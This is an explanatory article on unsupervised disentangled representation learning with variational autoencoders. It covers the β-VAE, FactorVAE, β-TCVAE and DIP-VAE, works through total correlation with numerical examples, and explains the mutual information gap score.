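# Unsupervised disentangled representation learning and its measurement by the mutual information gap and modularity scores

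## What a disentangled representation is meant to be

Disentangled representation learning trains a neural network to describe each input by a short list of numbers, so that each number tracks one underlying property of the data. For pictures of faces, the properties might be hair length, hair colour and the direction the head faces. In the unsupervised version, the network receives only the pictures, without the names of the properties or their values. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, give three reasons for wanting this harder version: people learn to pick out such properties without labels, labelling takes human labour, and human labellers can be inconsistent or leave out properties that they find hard to identify.

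### Factors and codes

The usual first test for disentanglement methods is dSprites, a set of small black-and-white pictures that Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released as a "unit test" for such methods. Each picture shows one white shape on a black background and is completely determined by five properties: the shape (square, ellipse or heart), its size (6 values), its rotation (40 values), its horizontal position (32 values) and its vertical position (32 values). Each of these properties is called a factor of variation, or factor, and v_k denotes the k-th factor.

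The picture is a grid of 64 × 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers. Moving the heart one step to the right changes many of these numbers, and turning it a little changes many of the same ones, so no single pixel represents position or rotation. An encoder is a neural network that takes the 4,096 pixel values and outputs a much shorter list, often of ten numbers. This list is the picture's code, and each number in it is a code dimension, z_j. Ideally, one code dimension, say z_3, rises steadily as the heart moves right and stays the same when the heart grows, turns, moves up or is replaced by a square. It doesn't matter which dimension tracks horizontal position or what scale it uses.

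Real networks come fairly close on this data. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) trained a β-VAE on the dSprites shapes and checked how each of its ten code dimensions responded to each factor. One dimension followed the horizontal position, another the vertical position and a third the size. Rotation took up two dimensions, which appeared to hold the sine and cosine of the angle. They reported no dimension that followed the type of shape. Kim and Mnih repeated the exercise a year later and also found that the method did not capture shape reliably.

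Disentangled representation learning assumes that data are generated from underlying factors. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) describe a two-step process in which nature, or a graphics program, first draws a value for every factor and then produces the picture from those values. The encoder has to infer the values from the picture.

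### The hopes

Much of the motivation goes back to Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*. They point out that a photograph mixes the effects of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They argue that a representation that separated these causes should be much more robust to the variation in natural data. They contrast disentangling with the older aim of invariance, in which a network discards whatever is irrelevant to its task. A network that only has to name the shape in a dSprites picture can discard the position, but its features are then useless for any later task that concerns position. Since later tasks are seldom known in advance, Bengio and colleagues recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

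A disentangled representation could also transfer to many tasks, because different tasks often depend on overlapping sets of factors. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) argues that each new task should need fewer labelled examples, because the learner can concentrate on the few parts of the representation that matter. To learn whether a shape lies in the left half of the picture, for example, it would only need to find a threshold on the number that encodes horizontal position. Higgins and colleagues add that such a representation could help with unfamiliar combinations of factors. In their example, a classifier that recognises a small green apple using only the code dimension for shape should work equally well on a big apple or a red one.

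The list of proposed advantages has since grown, and *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) includes interpretability and fairness. The case for fairness resembles Kim and Mnih's remark that a disentangled representation can be made insensitive to a nuisance factor by ignoring the dimensions that encode it. For example, a decision system could drop the dimensions that encode a person's sex. Disentanglement could also give users more control over generated images, letting them change hair colour without changing the face. All of these advantages began as arguments about what separating the factors should make possible, and the experimental support for them is uneven.

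### Three properties in place of one definition

Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Higgins and colleagues require each dimension of the representation to respond to one factor and hardly at all to the others. For Locatello and colleagues, the key intuition is that a change in one factor should change one dimension. The way the β-VAE encodes rotation meets the first criterion but not the second, because rotating the heart changes two dimensions.

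*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) deals with this by splitting the idea into three properties. Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams independently proposed nearly the same three, which they called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

Modularity means that each code dimension carries information about at most one factor. Let v_1 be the horizontal and v_2 the vertical position, and suppose the encoder outputs z_1 = v_1 + v_2 and z_2 = v_1 − v_2. A shape at position (10, 4) gets the code (14, 6). Moving it one step right changes the code to (15, 7), and moving it one step up instead changes the code to (15, 5). Both dimensions respond to both factors, so the code is not modular, even though it loses no information. Half the sum of the two dimensions gives v_1, and half their difference gives v_2.

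A representation is compact if it encodes each factor in one or very few code dimensions. Storing rotation as a sine and a cosine is less compact than storing the angle, but it gives similar rotations similar codes. Angles of 1° and 359°, for example, have nearly the same sine and cosine, but as plain numbers they lie at opposite ends of the scale. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore leave compactness out of their definition of disentanglement. They add that forcing a network to find a minimal code may trap training in poor solutions. Carbonneau and colleagues take a similar view of complicated factors such as facial expression, which one number is unlikely to describe.

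Explicitness means that a simple predictor, such as a weighted sum of the code dimensions, can recover the value of each factor. A code that tracks position and size perfectly but omits rotation is not explicit, although it may be modular and compact. Modularity alone does not show that a code is useful. Even a code that never changes is modular in the literal sense, because none of its dimensions carries information about more than one factor.

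Papers still use these terms differently. *L-VAE* (2025) describes modularity as whether a change in a factor affects only a single dimension, which Ridgeway and Mozer would call compactness. It describes explicitness as the ability to recover the input, whereas they mean the ability to recover the factors. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to check which property each one measured.

### Entropy, mutual information and independence

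"Carries information about" has an exact meaning, which rests on entropy. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, measured in bits:

H(v) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over the possible values. When n values are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n. Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one. Shape has three values and an entropy of about 1.58 bits. Entropy is lower when some values are more likely than others. For example, a variable that takes one value 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

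Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable when the other becomes known:

I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v | z)

Here H(v | z) is the average entropy of v that remains once z is known. Suppose a code dimension reveals only whether the shape is in the left or right half of the picture. This reduces the possible horizontal positions from 32 to 16 and the uncertainty from 5 bits to 4, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A dimension that revealed the exact horizontal position would score the full 5 bits, and one that encoded only the vertical position would score 0.

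Mutual information does not measure how easy the information is to use. If the positions v_1 and v_2 are each numbered from 0 to 31, one code dimension can hold both, as z_1 = 32v_1 + v_2. The position (3, 17) becomes 113. This dimension shares 5 bits with each of the two factors. Recovering v_1 only requires cutting the number line into 32 consecutive intervals, but recovering v_2 requires the remainder after division by 32, which no weighted sum can supply. Ridgeway and Mozer make the same point with two codes that each share 1 bit with a two-valued factor, where a straight line separates the factor's two values in only one of the codes.

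Two variables are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other, so their mutual information is zero. Equivalently, the probability of any pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. The factors in dSprites are independent because the dataset contains every combination of factor values exactly once. For example, 1/3 of the pictures show a heart, and 1/32 show a shape in the leftmost position. Hearts in the leftmost position make up 7,680 of the 737,280 pictures, or 1/96, which is the product of the two fractions.

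In the real world, factors often depend on each other. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of the type and colour of fruit. In a collection that is half bananas, all yellow, and half apples, split evenly between yellow and red, three quarters of the fruit is yellow. If type and colour were independent, yellow bananas would make up 1/2 × 3/4 = 37.5% of the collection. They actually make up 50%, and colour carries about 0.31 bits of information about type. Type and colour are still different concepts, but a code dimension that tracks one of them perfectly must carry some information about the other.

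Researchers differ on what makes something a factor. Kim and Mnih assume that factors vary independently, but acknowledge that this suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) reject independence as the criterion and propose that factors are properties with separate effects on the image, even if they tend to occur together. They give the example of a ball on a field, whose position could be described by coordinates (x, y) or by a distance and an angle from a fixed point. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, assuming independence favours x and y. Without that or some other assumption, there is no reason to treat either description as the true one. Locatello and colleagues proved much more generally that unlabelled data alone is not enough to identify the true factors.

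Independence between the dimensions of a code does not guarantee disentanglement either. Higgins and colleagues note that older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis can easily produce independent dimensions, but these do not in general line up with the factors. According to *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), most approaches assume that the target factors are known in advance, although in real data they may not be.

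### The variational autoencoder

Most unsupervised methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced. The encoder takes a picture x and puts out two numbers for each code dimension, a mean μ_j and a variance σ_j². These define a bell curve, and the model draws z_j at random from it. The code is therefore noisy: the same picture gives a slightly different code each time. The decoder takes the noisy code and tries to rebuild the picture. Training adjusts both networks so as to make the following quantity, averaged over the data, as large as possible:

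E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the reconstruction term. For dSprites, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is white, and p(x | z) is the probability that these outputs give to the actual picture. If the decoder gives a white pixel a probability of 0.9, that pixel adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the total; at a probability of 0.5, it would add −0.69. The E stands for the average over random draws of the code.

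The second part is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) lies from a fixed distribution p(z). The usual choice for p(z) is a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, for every code dimension independently. The penalty for one dimension is then ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder gives every picture a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the penalty is zero, but the dimension is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 specifies the value precisely and gives a penalty of 3.8. Training thus favours codes that depart from the standard bell curve only where this improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty. Higgins and colleagues could distinguish the used dimensions of their model from the unused ones because the unused ones had a penalty close to zero.

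After training, researchers usually discard the noise and use the means as the representation, called the mean code. The decoder received the sampled code, which includes the noise, during training. Neither part of the objective refers to position, size or any other factor, so if the factors end up in separate dimensions, something else about the method or the data must be responsible.

### Test data with known factors

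Five sets of pictures recur in the literature, of which dSprites is the simplest. Shapes3D contains 480,000 colour pictures of a solid object in a room, one for each combination of 4 shapes, 8 sizes, 15 orientations and 10 colours each for the floor, the wall and the object. SmallNORB consists of greyscale photographs of 50 toys, taken from 9 camera heights and 18 directions under 6 lighting conditions. Cars3D shows car models from different viewpoints, and MPI3D includes real photographs of a robotic arm. Locatello and colleagues added three harder versions of dSprites: one with randomly coloured shapes, one with a noisy background, and one with a random patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* as the background.

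These collections matter because nearly every score compares the code with the true factor values. Some scores also require new pictures in which one factor stays fixed while the rest vary, so the researcher needs either the program that made the original pictures or a collection that covers the combinations of factor values. Locatello and colleagues kept the factors hidden during training but assumed full access to the generating process during scoring. Kim and Mnih acknowledge the problem that these scores don't work when the true factors are unavailable, which is precisely when unsupervised disentangling is useful. They defend the scores as a standard for testing future scores that don't need known factors.

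The lack of factor labels is still a problem. In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025) studied images of plankton, yeast and human cells, which have no such labels. They trained a model on a textured variant of dSprites, then adapted it to the microscope images, and computed disentanglement scores on the synthetic data before and after the adaptation. These scores show whether the factors stayed separated on the synthetic data, which is only indirect evidence about the microscope images.

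Results from the standard datasets also have limits, which Locatello and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. The pictures are mostly synthetic, and the factors are few, independent and evenly distributed. The fruit collection above would violate two of those conditions.

### Latent traversals

Before there were scores, researchers judged their models by eye, using latent traversals. In a latent traversal, one encodes a picture, changes a single code dimension in small steps while holding the others fixed, and decodes the result at each step. If a heart in the picture moves from left to right and nothing else changes, that dimension controls horizontal position. Higgins and colleagues varied each dimension from −3 to 3, which is three standard deviations either side of the mean of a standard normal distribution. On photographs of celebrities, one dimension of an ordinary VAE changed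 the direction of the face together with the expression, the presence of glasses and the apparent gender, whereas their β-VAE turned the head with less change to the other features. On pictures of chairs, the β-VAE generated an armchair with a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the training data.

Traversals are good at exposing failure, but Kim and Mnih object that they are too slow and too subjective for ranking methods. A fair comparison would mean inspecting many traversals, from many starting pictures, at many points in training and for many random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run). When they compared the β-VAE with their own FactorVAE on Shapes3D, the traversals of the best model from each method captured the factors, but across many seeds both methods struggled to separate shape from size. Printing only the best model's traversals would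 have hidden this problem. For photographs without known factors, Kim and Mnih saw no alternative to judging by eye.

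## How variational autoencoders are trained to separate factors without labels

The β-VAE and five later methods keep the encoder and decoder of an ordinary VAE and change only the objective. All six leave the reconstruction term as it is and alter or add to the penalty, with the β-VAE changing only the penalty's weight, β.

To improve the encoder, the training algorithm has to calculate how a small change in the encoder's outputs would affect the reconstruction, which is difficult if the code is a random draw. Kingma and Welling solved this problem in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) by rewriting the draw. In the form that is now standard, the sampled code is the mean code plus noise: z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε, where ε is a random number from a standard bell curve.

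### A heavier penalty: the β-VAE

Higgins and colleagues multiply the penalty by a constant, β:

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) reports that Higgins and colleagues used values from 4 to 250, depending on the data set. The earlier example, a code dimension with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, had a penalty of 3.8 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) With β = 4 the penalty becomes 15.2, so this much precision is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 15.2. The encoder therefore learns to send less information, and the rebuilt pictures lose detail.

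There is no formula for the right β. Higgins and colleagues suggested tuning it with a small amount of label information, or by visual inspection if there are no labels. In later experiments reported in *L-VAE*, the results were highly sensitive to β. On dSprites, raising β from 1 to 2 improved disentanglement and worsened reconstruction, as expected. On MPI3D, however, values below 1 tended to give both better disentanglement and better reconstruction. The L-VAE model therefore learns the weight during training. An earlier alternative, ControlVAE, keeps adjusting β to hold the penalty at a target level, but the user has to choose the target.

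### Raising the capacity gradually: AnnealedVAE

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat each code dimension as a noisy channel that carries information from the encoder to the decoder. The average penalty is an upper limit on how much information the channels carry per picture. Instead of making information expensive throughout training, they set a target C for the penalty and raise it slowly:

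E[log p(x | z)] − γ |KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

The loss penalizes the absolute difference between the KL divergence and a target C, so falling short of the target is penalized as much as exceeding it. "Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" sets the penalty's weight, γ, to 1,000, so a model that is 0.1 nats away from the target in either direction incurs a penalty of 100. The paper raises C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps on dSprites, and to 50 nats on photographs of celebrities. Locatello and colleagues later named this method AnnealedVAE.

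Some factors matter more than others for rebuilding a picture. Reconstructing a heart a few pixels out of place makes many pixels wrong, whereas a slightly wrong angle affects only the edges. Burgess and colleagues tested this with a simplified model that received the true factors of each dSprites picture, added an adjustable amount of noise to each factor and rebuilt the picture from the noisy values. With less than 5 nats of information, the model transmitted only the two position factors, and the reconstructions were blurry blobs in the right place. It began to transmit size at about 6 nats. By 15.4 nats the reconstructions had the right shape, and by 23.8 nats they also had the right rotation.

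This experiment shows the order in which factors become worth encoding. The model received the factors already separated, so the experiment doesn't show that an encoder without access to them would put each one in its own dimension. For the unsupervised version, Burgess and colleagues presented traversals on coloured dSprites but gave no disentanglement scores. In the traversals, separate dimensions controlled position, size, shape and rotation, and three more controlled colour. The reconstructions were sharper than those of the original β-VAE.

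### Splitting the penalty into three parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, explained the effect of β by taking the penalty apart. Their derivation uses the aggregated posterior, q(z), which is the distribution of sampled codes over the whole data set. For N pictures it is the average of the N bell curves that the encoder produces:

q(z) = (1/N) Σ_n q(z | x_n)

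They also need q(z_j), the distribution of one code dimension over the data set. Multiplying these distributions gives ∏_j q(z_j), the distribution the codes would have if each dimension kept its own distribution but was independent of the others.

The penalty is the average of log q(z | x) − log p(z), over all pictures and over random draws of the code. Adding and subtracting log q(z) and log ∏_j q(z_j) changes nothing, but allows a regrouping:

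log q(z | x) − log p(z) = [log q(z | x) − log q(z)] + [log q(z) − log ∏_j q(z_j)] + [log ∏_j q(z_j) − log p(z)]

The average of each bracket is a familiar quantity. Because p(z) is itself a product of independent bell curves, the last bracket becomes a sum over dimensions. The result is:

average penalty = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏_j q(z_j)) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between picture and code, which measures how well a sampled code identifies the picture it came from. KL(q(z) ‖ ∏_j q(z_j)) is the total correlation, which is zero when the dimensions are independent. The remaining sum measures how far each dimension, taken separately, is from the standard normal distribution.

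An example with two code dimensions shows how the penalty divides into its parts. The means in each dimension are normally distributed over the data set with variance 0.75, and the encoder adds normal noise with variance 0.25. Each sampled dimension therefore has variance 1 and matches the standard normal distribution. The two means have a correlation of 0.8, but the noise is independent in the two dimensions, so it reduces the correlation between the sampled codes to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The total correlation of two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.223 nats here. The whole penalty is 1.386 nats, made up of 1.163 for information, 0.223 for total correlation and 0 for the distance of each dimension from the standard normal distribution.

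If the two means were independent, the penalty would still be 1.386 nats, but all of it would be information about the picture. Independent dimensions carry more information for the same penalty, so training somewhat discourages overlap between dimensions even in an ordinary VAE.

### Penalising total correlation alone

The β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β. In the example, β = 4 raises the penalty on total correlation from 0.223 to 0.892 and the penalty on information from 1.163 to 4.652. The model can lower its total penalty by making the dimensions more independent or by discarding information about the picture, which harms the reconstruction. Kim and Mnih give the same explanation but split the penalty into two parts. They add that when β is too high, the code contains too little information to recover the factors, so disentanglement is best at an intermediate value.

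Both teams independently proposed to increase the weight on total correlation only. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds it to the ordinary objective with a weight γ:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − γ KL(q(z) ‖ ∏_j q(z_j))

The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues changes the weight inside the three-part split:

E[log p(x | z)] − I(x; z) − β KL(q(z) ‖ ∏_j q(z_j)) − Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE have the same objective in different notation. The ordinary VAE penalty already contains the total correlation once, so FactorVAE with γ = 5 corresponds to β-TCVAE with β = 6. In practice, the methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation.

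A low total correlation is not enough by itself because, as Kim and Mnih point out, an encoder that ignores the picture and outputs pure noise has a total correlation of zero. The reconstruction term rules this out. Chen and colleagues also tried removing the penalty on information and found no significant difference, which suggests that the penalty does little harm at its ordinary weight and that the β-VAE's problem comes from multiplying it by β. The β-TCVAE is still in use. *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) applies it to simulated fluid flows.

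### Estimating the total correlation

The total correlation is hard to calculate because q(z) combines one bell curve for every picture. On dSprites, calculating the exact density at a single code would require the encoder's output for all 737,280 pictures, and the encoder changes after every training step. Both methods therefore work from a minibatch, the small random set of pictures that the network processes in one step.

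A simple average over a minibatch gives a poor estimate of a code's density. Suppose a data set has 1,000 pictures whose codes hardly overlap, and a code z came from picture 7. The bell curve for picture 7 might have a height of 4 at z, and every other curve a height near 0. The true density at z is then about 4/1,000, or 0.004. But a random minibatch of 100 pictures leaves out picture 7 nine times out of ten, and the estimate is then close to zero.

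Chen and colleagues make sure that the batch includes the picture behind each code, and reduce the weights to compensate. For a minibatch of M pictures out of N, their estimate is:

log q(z) ≈ log [ (1/(NM)) Σ_m q(z | x_m) ]

The sum runs over the pictures in the batch. The same formula, applied to one dimension at a time, estimates each log q(z_j). Subtracting these from log q(z) and averaging over the batch gives the total correlation. The method needs no extra network or settings, but it underestimates log q(z) on average. In the example, it puts the density at 4/100,000 instead of 4/1,000. Part of this error doesn't affect how training updates the network, because dividing by a fixed number inside a logarithm only subtracts a constant. A version that gives the source picture its correct weight of 1/N performed about as well in Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests.

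Kim and Mnih had no success with a batch estimate of q(z), so FactorVAE trains a third network, a discriminator, to tell real codes from shuffled ones. The algorithm shuffles a batch by rearranging the values of each code dimension separately. For example, the codes (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) might become (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Each dimension keeps its values but loses its link to the others, so shuffled codes behave like draws from ∏_j q(z_j).

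The discriminator outputs the probability D(z) that a code z is real. The estimate of total correlation is the average of ln[D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over real codes. If the dimensions are already independent, shuffling makes no difference, so D(z) = 0.5 and the estimate is ln 1 = 0. If the discriminator gave every real code a probability of 0.8, the estimate would be ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Each round of training first updates the encoder and decoder to lower the whole objective, including this estimate, and then updates the discriminator on a fresh batch.

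Training two networks against each other on images is often unstable, because real and generated images hardly overlap and the discriminator tells them apart too easily. Codes of ten numbers overlap much more, and Kim and Mnih found training stable with batches of 64. But the discriminator's estimate depends on how well it has learned to tell the codes apart, and Locatello and colleagues note that the estimate is consistently too low.

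### Matching covariances: DIP-VAE

DIP-VAE (for "disentangled inferred prior"), a method from Kumar and colleagues, avoids both estimators. It pushes q(z) towards the standard bell curve by comparing only variances and covariances. Covariance measures how much two variables rise and fall together. A minibatch is enough to estimate these quantities directly.

Because the encoder's noise is independent in each dimension, it adds to the variances and leaves the covariances alone. The covariance between two sampled dimensions therefore equals the covariance between their means. This led Kumar and colleagues to two versions. DIP-VAE-I subtracts the following penalty from the ordinary VAE objective:

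λ_od Σ_{i≠j} Cov(μ_i, μ_j)² + λ_d Σ_i (Var(μ_i) − 1)²

DIP-VAE-II uses the sampled codes instead:

λ_od Σ_{i≠j} Cov(z_i, z_j)² + λ_d Σ_i (Var(z_i) − 1)²

The weights λ_od and λ_d set the strength of the two sums. The covariances are the same in both versions, so the versions differ in the variances. DIP-VAE-I pushes the variance of the means towards 1, which keeps every dimension in use. DIP-VAE-II pushes the combined variance of the means and noise towards 1, so a dimension can reach this target through noise alone. Kumar and colleagues expected DIP-VAE-II to work better when the code has more dimensions than the data have factors, since forcing the spare dimensions to stay active could split one factor across several dimensions.

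Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. If z_1 is distributed symmetrically about zero and z_2 is its square, their covariance is zero, although z_1 determines z_2. Kumar and colleagues mention that one could also penalise higher-order statistics.

### The results of 2018

Chen and colleagues compared β-TCVAE with β-VAE, FactorVAE and InfoGAN, which trains an image generator against a discriminator and has no VAE encoder. They used dSprites and 3D Faces, a set of synthetic faces that vary in horizontal angle (21 values), vertical angle (11) and lighting (11). They scored the methods with their own mutual information gap (MIG), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when one code dimension shares much more information with a factor than any other dimension does. The score excluded the shapes in dSprites and the 50 identities in 3D Faces, although these also varied.

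The best β-TCVAE on dSprites scored 0.53, only slightly more than the best β-VAE at 0.50. The advantage was clearer in typical runs, where β-TCVAE generally had the highest median score, close to the best score any method achieved. Yet half of its runs could turn out poorly, even though they differed only in their random starting points. As β rose, β-TCVAE also balanced disentanglement and fit to the data better than β-VAE did.

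One experiment tested whether independence between latent variables goes with disentanglement by averaging total correlation and the mutual information gap (MIG) over 40 random starts for each value of β. Lower total correlation was strongly associated with higher MIG for β-TCVAE. The association was weaker for β-VAE, as expected if a high β also removes useful information from the code.

"Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders" also tested uneven or dependent factors in 3D Faces, using only the two angles and making the most common combination four times as likely as the rarest. Training produced good models less often, but β-TCVAE still did better than β-VAE and InfoGAN. A method that penalises dependence between latent dimensions can therefore handle some dependence between the factors, at least in this small case.

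The comparison favoured β-TCVAE in two ways. Chen and colleagues chose β = 4 for β-VAE and β = 6 for β-TCVAE from earlier runs scored with the true factors, which a user without labels could not do. On dSprites, they also used fully connected networks for all the VAEs. They found that FactorVAE performs poorly with these networks, even worse than β-VAE, although it has the same objective as β-TCVAE. In a larger comparison, Locatello and colleagues later found no consistently best method.

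### Independent samples, correlated means

All these penalties except DIP-VAE-I's apply to the noisy sampled codes, but after training people normally use the mean codes. Locatello and colleagues checked whether independence in the sampled codes carries over to the mean codes. For each trained model, they encoded 10,000 images, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the codes and calculated its total correlation, once for the sampled codes and once for the mean codes.

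The methods mostly worked as intended on the sampled codes. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger penalties lowered the total correlation on every data set. FactorVAE's total correlation was low on every data set except SmallNORB, though stronger penalties didn't lower it further. For the mean codes, however, stronger penalties increased the total correlation substantially in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, and to a lesser extent in FactorVAE. AnnealedVAE's mean codes had a very high total correlation overall. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes the same mismatch between sampled and mean codes in β-TCVAE and FactorVAE.

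The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. At first the means had variance 0.75 and a correlation of 0.8, which gives a total correlation of 0.223 nats for the samples and 0.511 for the means. Suppose a stronger penalty shrinks the variance of the means to 0.1 and raises the noise variance to 0.9, while the correlation between the means rises to 0.9. The correlation between the samples is then 0.09, so their total correlation falls to 0.004 nats, while that of the means rises to 0.830. The penalty is computed on the samples, where the added noise masks the dependence between the means.

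DIP-VAE-I prevents the model from lowering the covariance of the means just by shrinking them. It heavily penalises a variance of 0.1 in the means, and once the variance is back at 1, the covariance equals the correlation, so a small covariance indicates a weak correlation. DIP-VAE-II would accept two means with variance 0.1 and covariance 0.09 almost without penalty, even though their correlation is 0.9, because the sampled dimensions each have variance 1 and their covariance is only 0.09. This fits the results of Locatello and colleagues, who found that the means had consistently low total correlation in DIP-VAE-I, but in DIP-VAE-II only on Shapes3D and not on dSprites or MPI3D.

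DIP-VAE-I scores well partly because the measurement uses a fitted Gaussian, which captures only correlations, and correlations are what the method penalises. When Locatello and colleagues measured mutual information instead, it increased with the strength of the penalty, for both the means and the samples. The method makes the means uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent.

Much of the correlation in the mean codes comes from dimensions that the model hardly uses. *Be More Active!* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2023) attributes the lower disentanglement of mean codes, compared with sampled codes, to these "passive" dimensions, whose means barely move and whose noise has a variance of about 1. Correlation ignores scale, so even tiny movements count fully in the mean code, but noise masks them in the sampled code. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) measured the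 effect in β-VAEs and a related model. Active dimensions had average correlations of 0.03 to 0.04 with each other, while passive dimensions had correlations of 0.17 to 0.23 with both active dimensions and each other.

Passive dimensions sometimes carry information in the mean code, so dropping them is an imperfect remedy. Clapham and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 128 code dimensions on dSprites, and 118 of them became passive. After they rescaled all dimensions to the same variance, adding the passive ones improved the accuracy of predicting size by 7 percentage points, rotation by 8 and position by 18 to 22. The choice between means and samples also affects published scores, because Chen and colleagues defined MIG on sampled codes, whereas Locatello and colleagues computed it on mean codes.

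## The mutual information gap, step by step

Chen and colleagues designed the mutual information gap (MIG) to avoid training a classifier, because they found that scores based on classifiers depend heavily on how one sets the classifier up. For K known factors, MIG is:

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_a; v_k) − I(z_b; v_k)] / H(v_k)

Here z_a is the code dimension that shares the most information with the factor v_k, and z_b is the runner-up. Each factor has its own z_a and z_b. The calculation has five steps:

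1. Encode pictures whose factor values are known.
2. Estimate the mutual information between every factor and every code dimension. With four factors and ten code dimensions, this gives a table of 40 numbers, the factor-code matrix.
3. For each factor, subtract the second-largest number from the largest.
4. Divide the difference by the factor's entropy.
5. Average the results over the factors.

Suppose one dimension shares 2.1 bits with the size of a dSprites shape and the next-highest dimension shares 0.3 bits, a gap of 1.8 bits. Size has six equally likely values and an entropy of 2.58 bits, so it contributes 1.8/2.58 = 0.70 to the average. The same gap for rotation, which has 40 values and an entropy of 5.32 bits, would contribute only 0.34. A dimension can't share more information with a factor than the factor's entropy, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

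Chen and colleagues give two reasons for subtracting the second-largest entry instead of just averaging the largest ones. First, if the code is a rotated version of the factors, as with the sum and difference of two positions, several dimensions each hold a fair amount of information about the same factor. Second, if one dimension already tracks a factor reliably, no other dimension needs to track it. The gap is small when the code is rotated or when a second dimension duplicates the first.

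### Four small codes

In this example, two independent factors, v_1 and v_2, each have four equally likely values from 0 to 3, so each has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The table gives the factor-code matrices, in bits, for four codes with three dimensions each.

| Case | Code | Factor | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 | Gap / entropy | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z_1 = v_1, z_2 = v_2, z_3 noise | v_1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
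| | | v_2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| B | z_1 = v_1, z_2 = v_1, z_3 = v_2 | v_1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | | v_2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| C | z_1 = 4v_1 + v_2, z_2 and z_3 noise | v_1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | | v_2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| D | z_1 = v_1 + v_2, z_2 = v_1 − v_2, z_3 noise | v_1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | | v_2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | |

Case A is the ideal. Each factor has one dimension that determines it completely, and the other dimensions contain no information about it, so both gaps are (2 − 0)/2 = 1. With real samples, the noise dimension would appear to share a tiny amount of information with the factors by chance, so MIG would be slightly below 1.

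In case B, two dimensions copy v_1. The gap for v_1 is therefore (2 − 2)/2 = 0, while the gap for v_2 is 1, so the MIG is their average, 0.5. Deleting z_2 would raise the score to 1 without losing any information about the factors. No dimension mixes the factors, so MIG is penalising a lack of compactness, which Ridgeway and Mozer deliberately left out of their definition of disentanglement.

The same penalty applies to a rotation stored as a sine and a cosine. For 40 equally spaced angles, the sine alone narrows the angle to two possibilities, except at two angles that it identifies uniquely. It therefore shares 5.32 − 0.95 = 4.37 bits with the angle. The cosine shares the same amount, so the gap is zero, even though the sine and cosine together determine the angle. On the four dSprites factors that Chen and colleagues scored, a model that encoded rotation this way and the other three perfectly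 would get a MIG of only 0.75.

In case C, a single number holds both factors, like the earlier position code 32v_1 + v_2. This number shares the full 2 bits with each factor and the other dimensions share no information with either, so both gaps are 1. MIG therefore gives this code the same score as the ideal one, even though changing either factor changes the same number. MIG only compares the dimensions for each factor. Detecting that one dimension holds both factors requires comparing the factors for each dimension, as the modularity score does.

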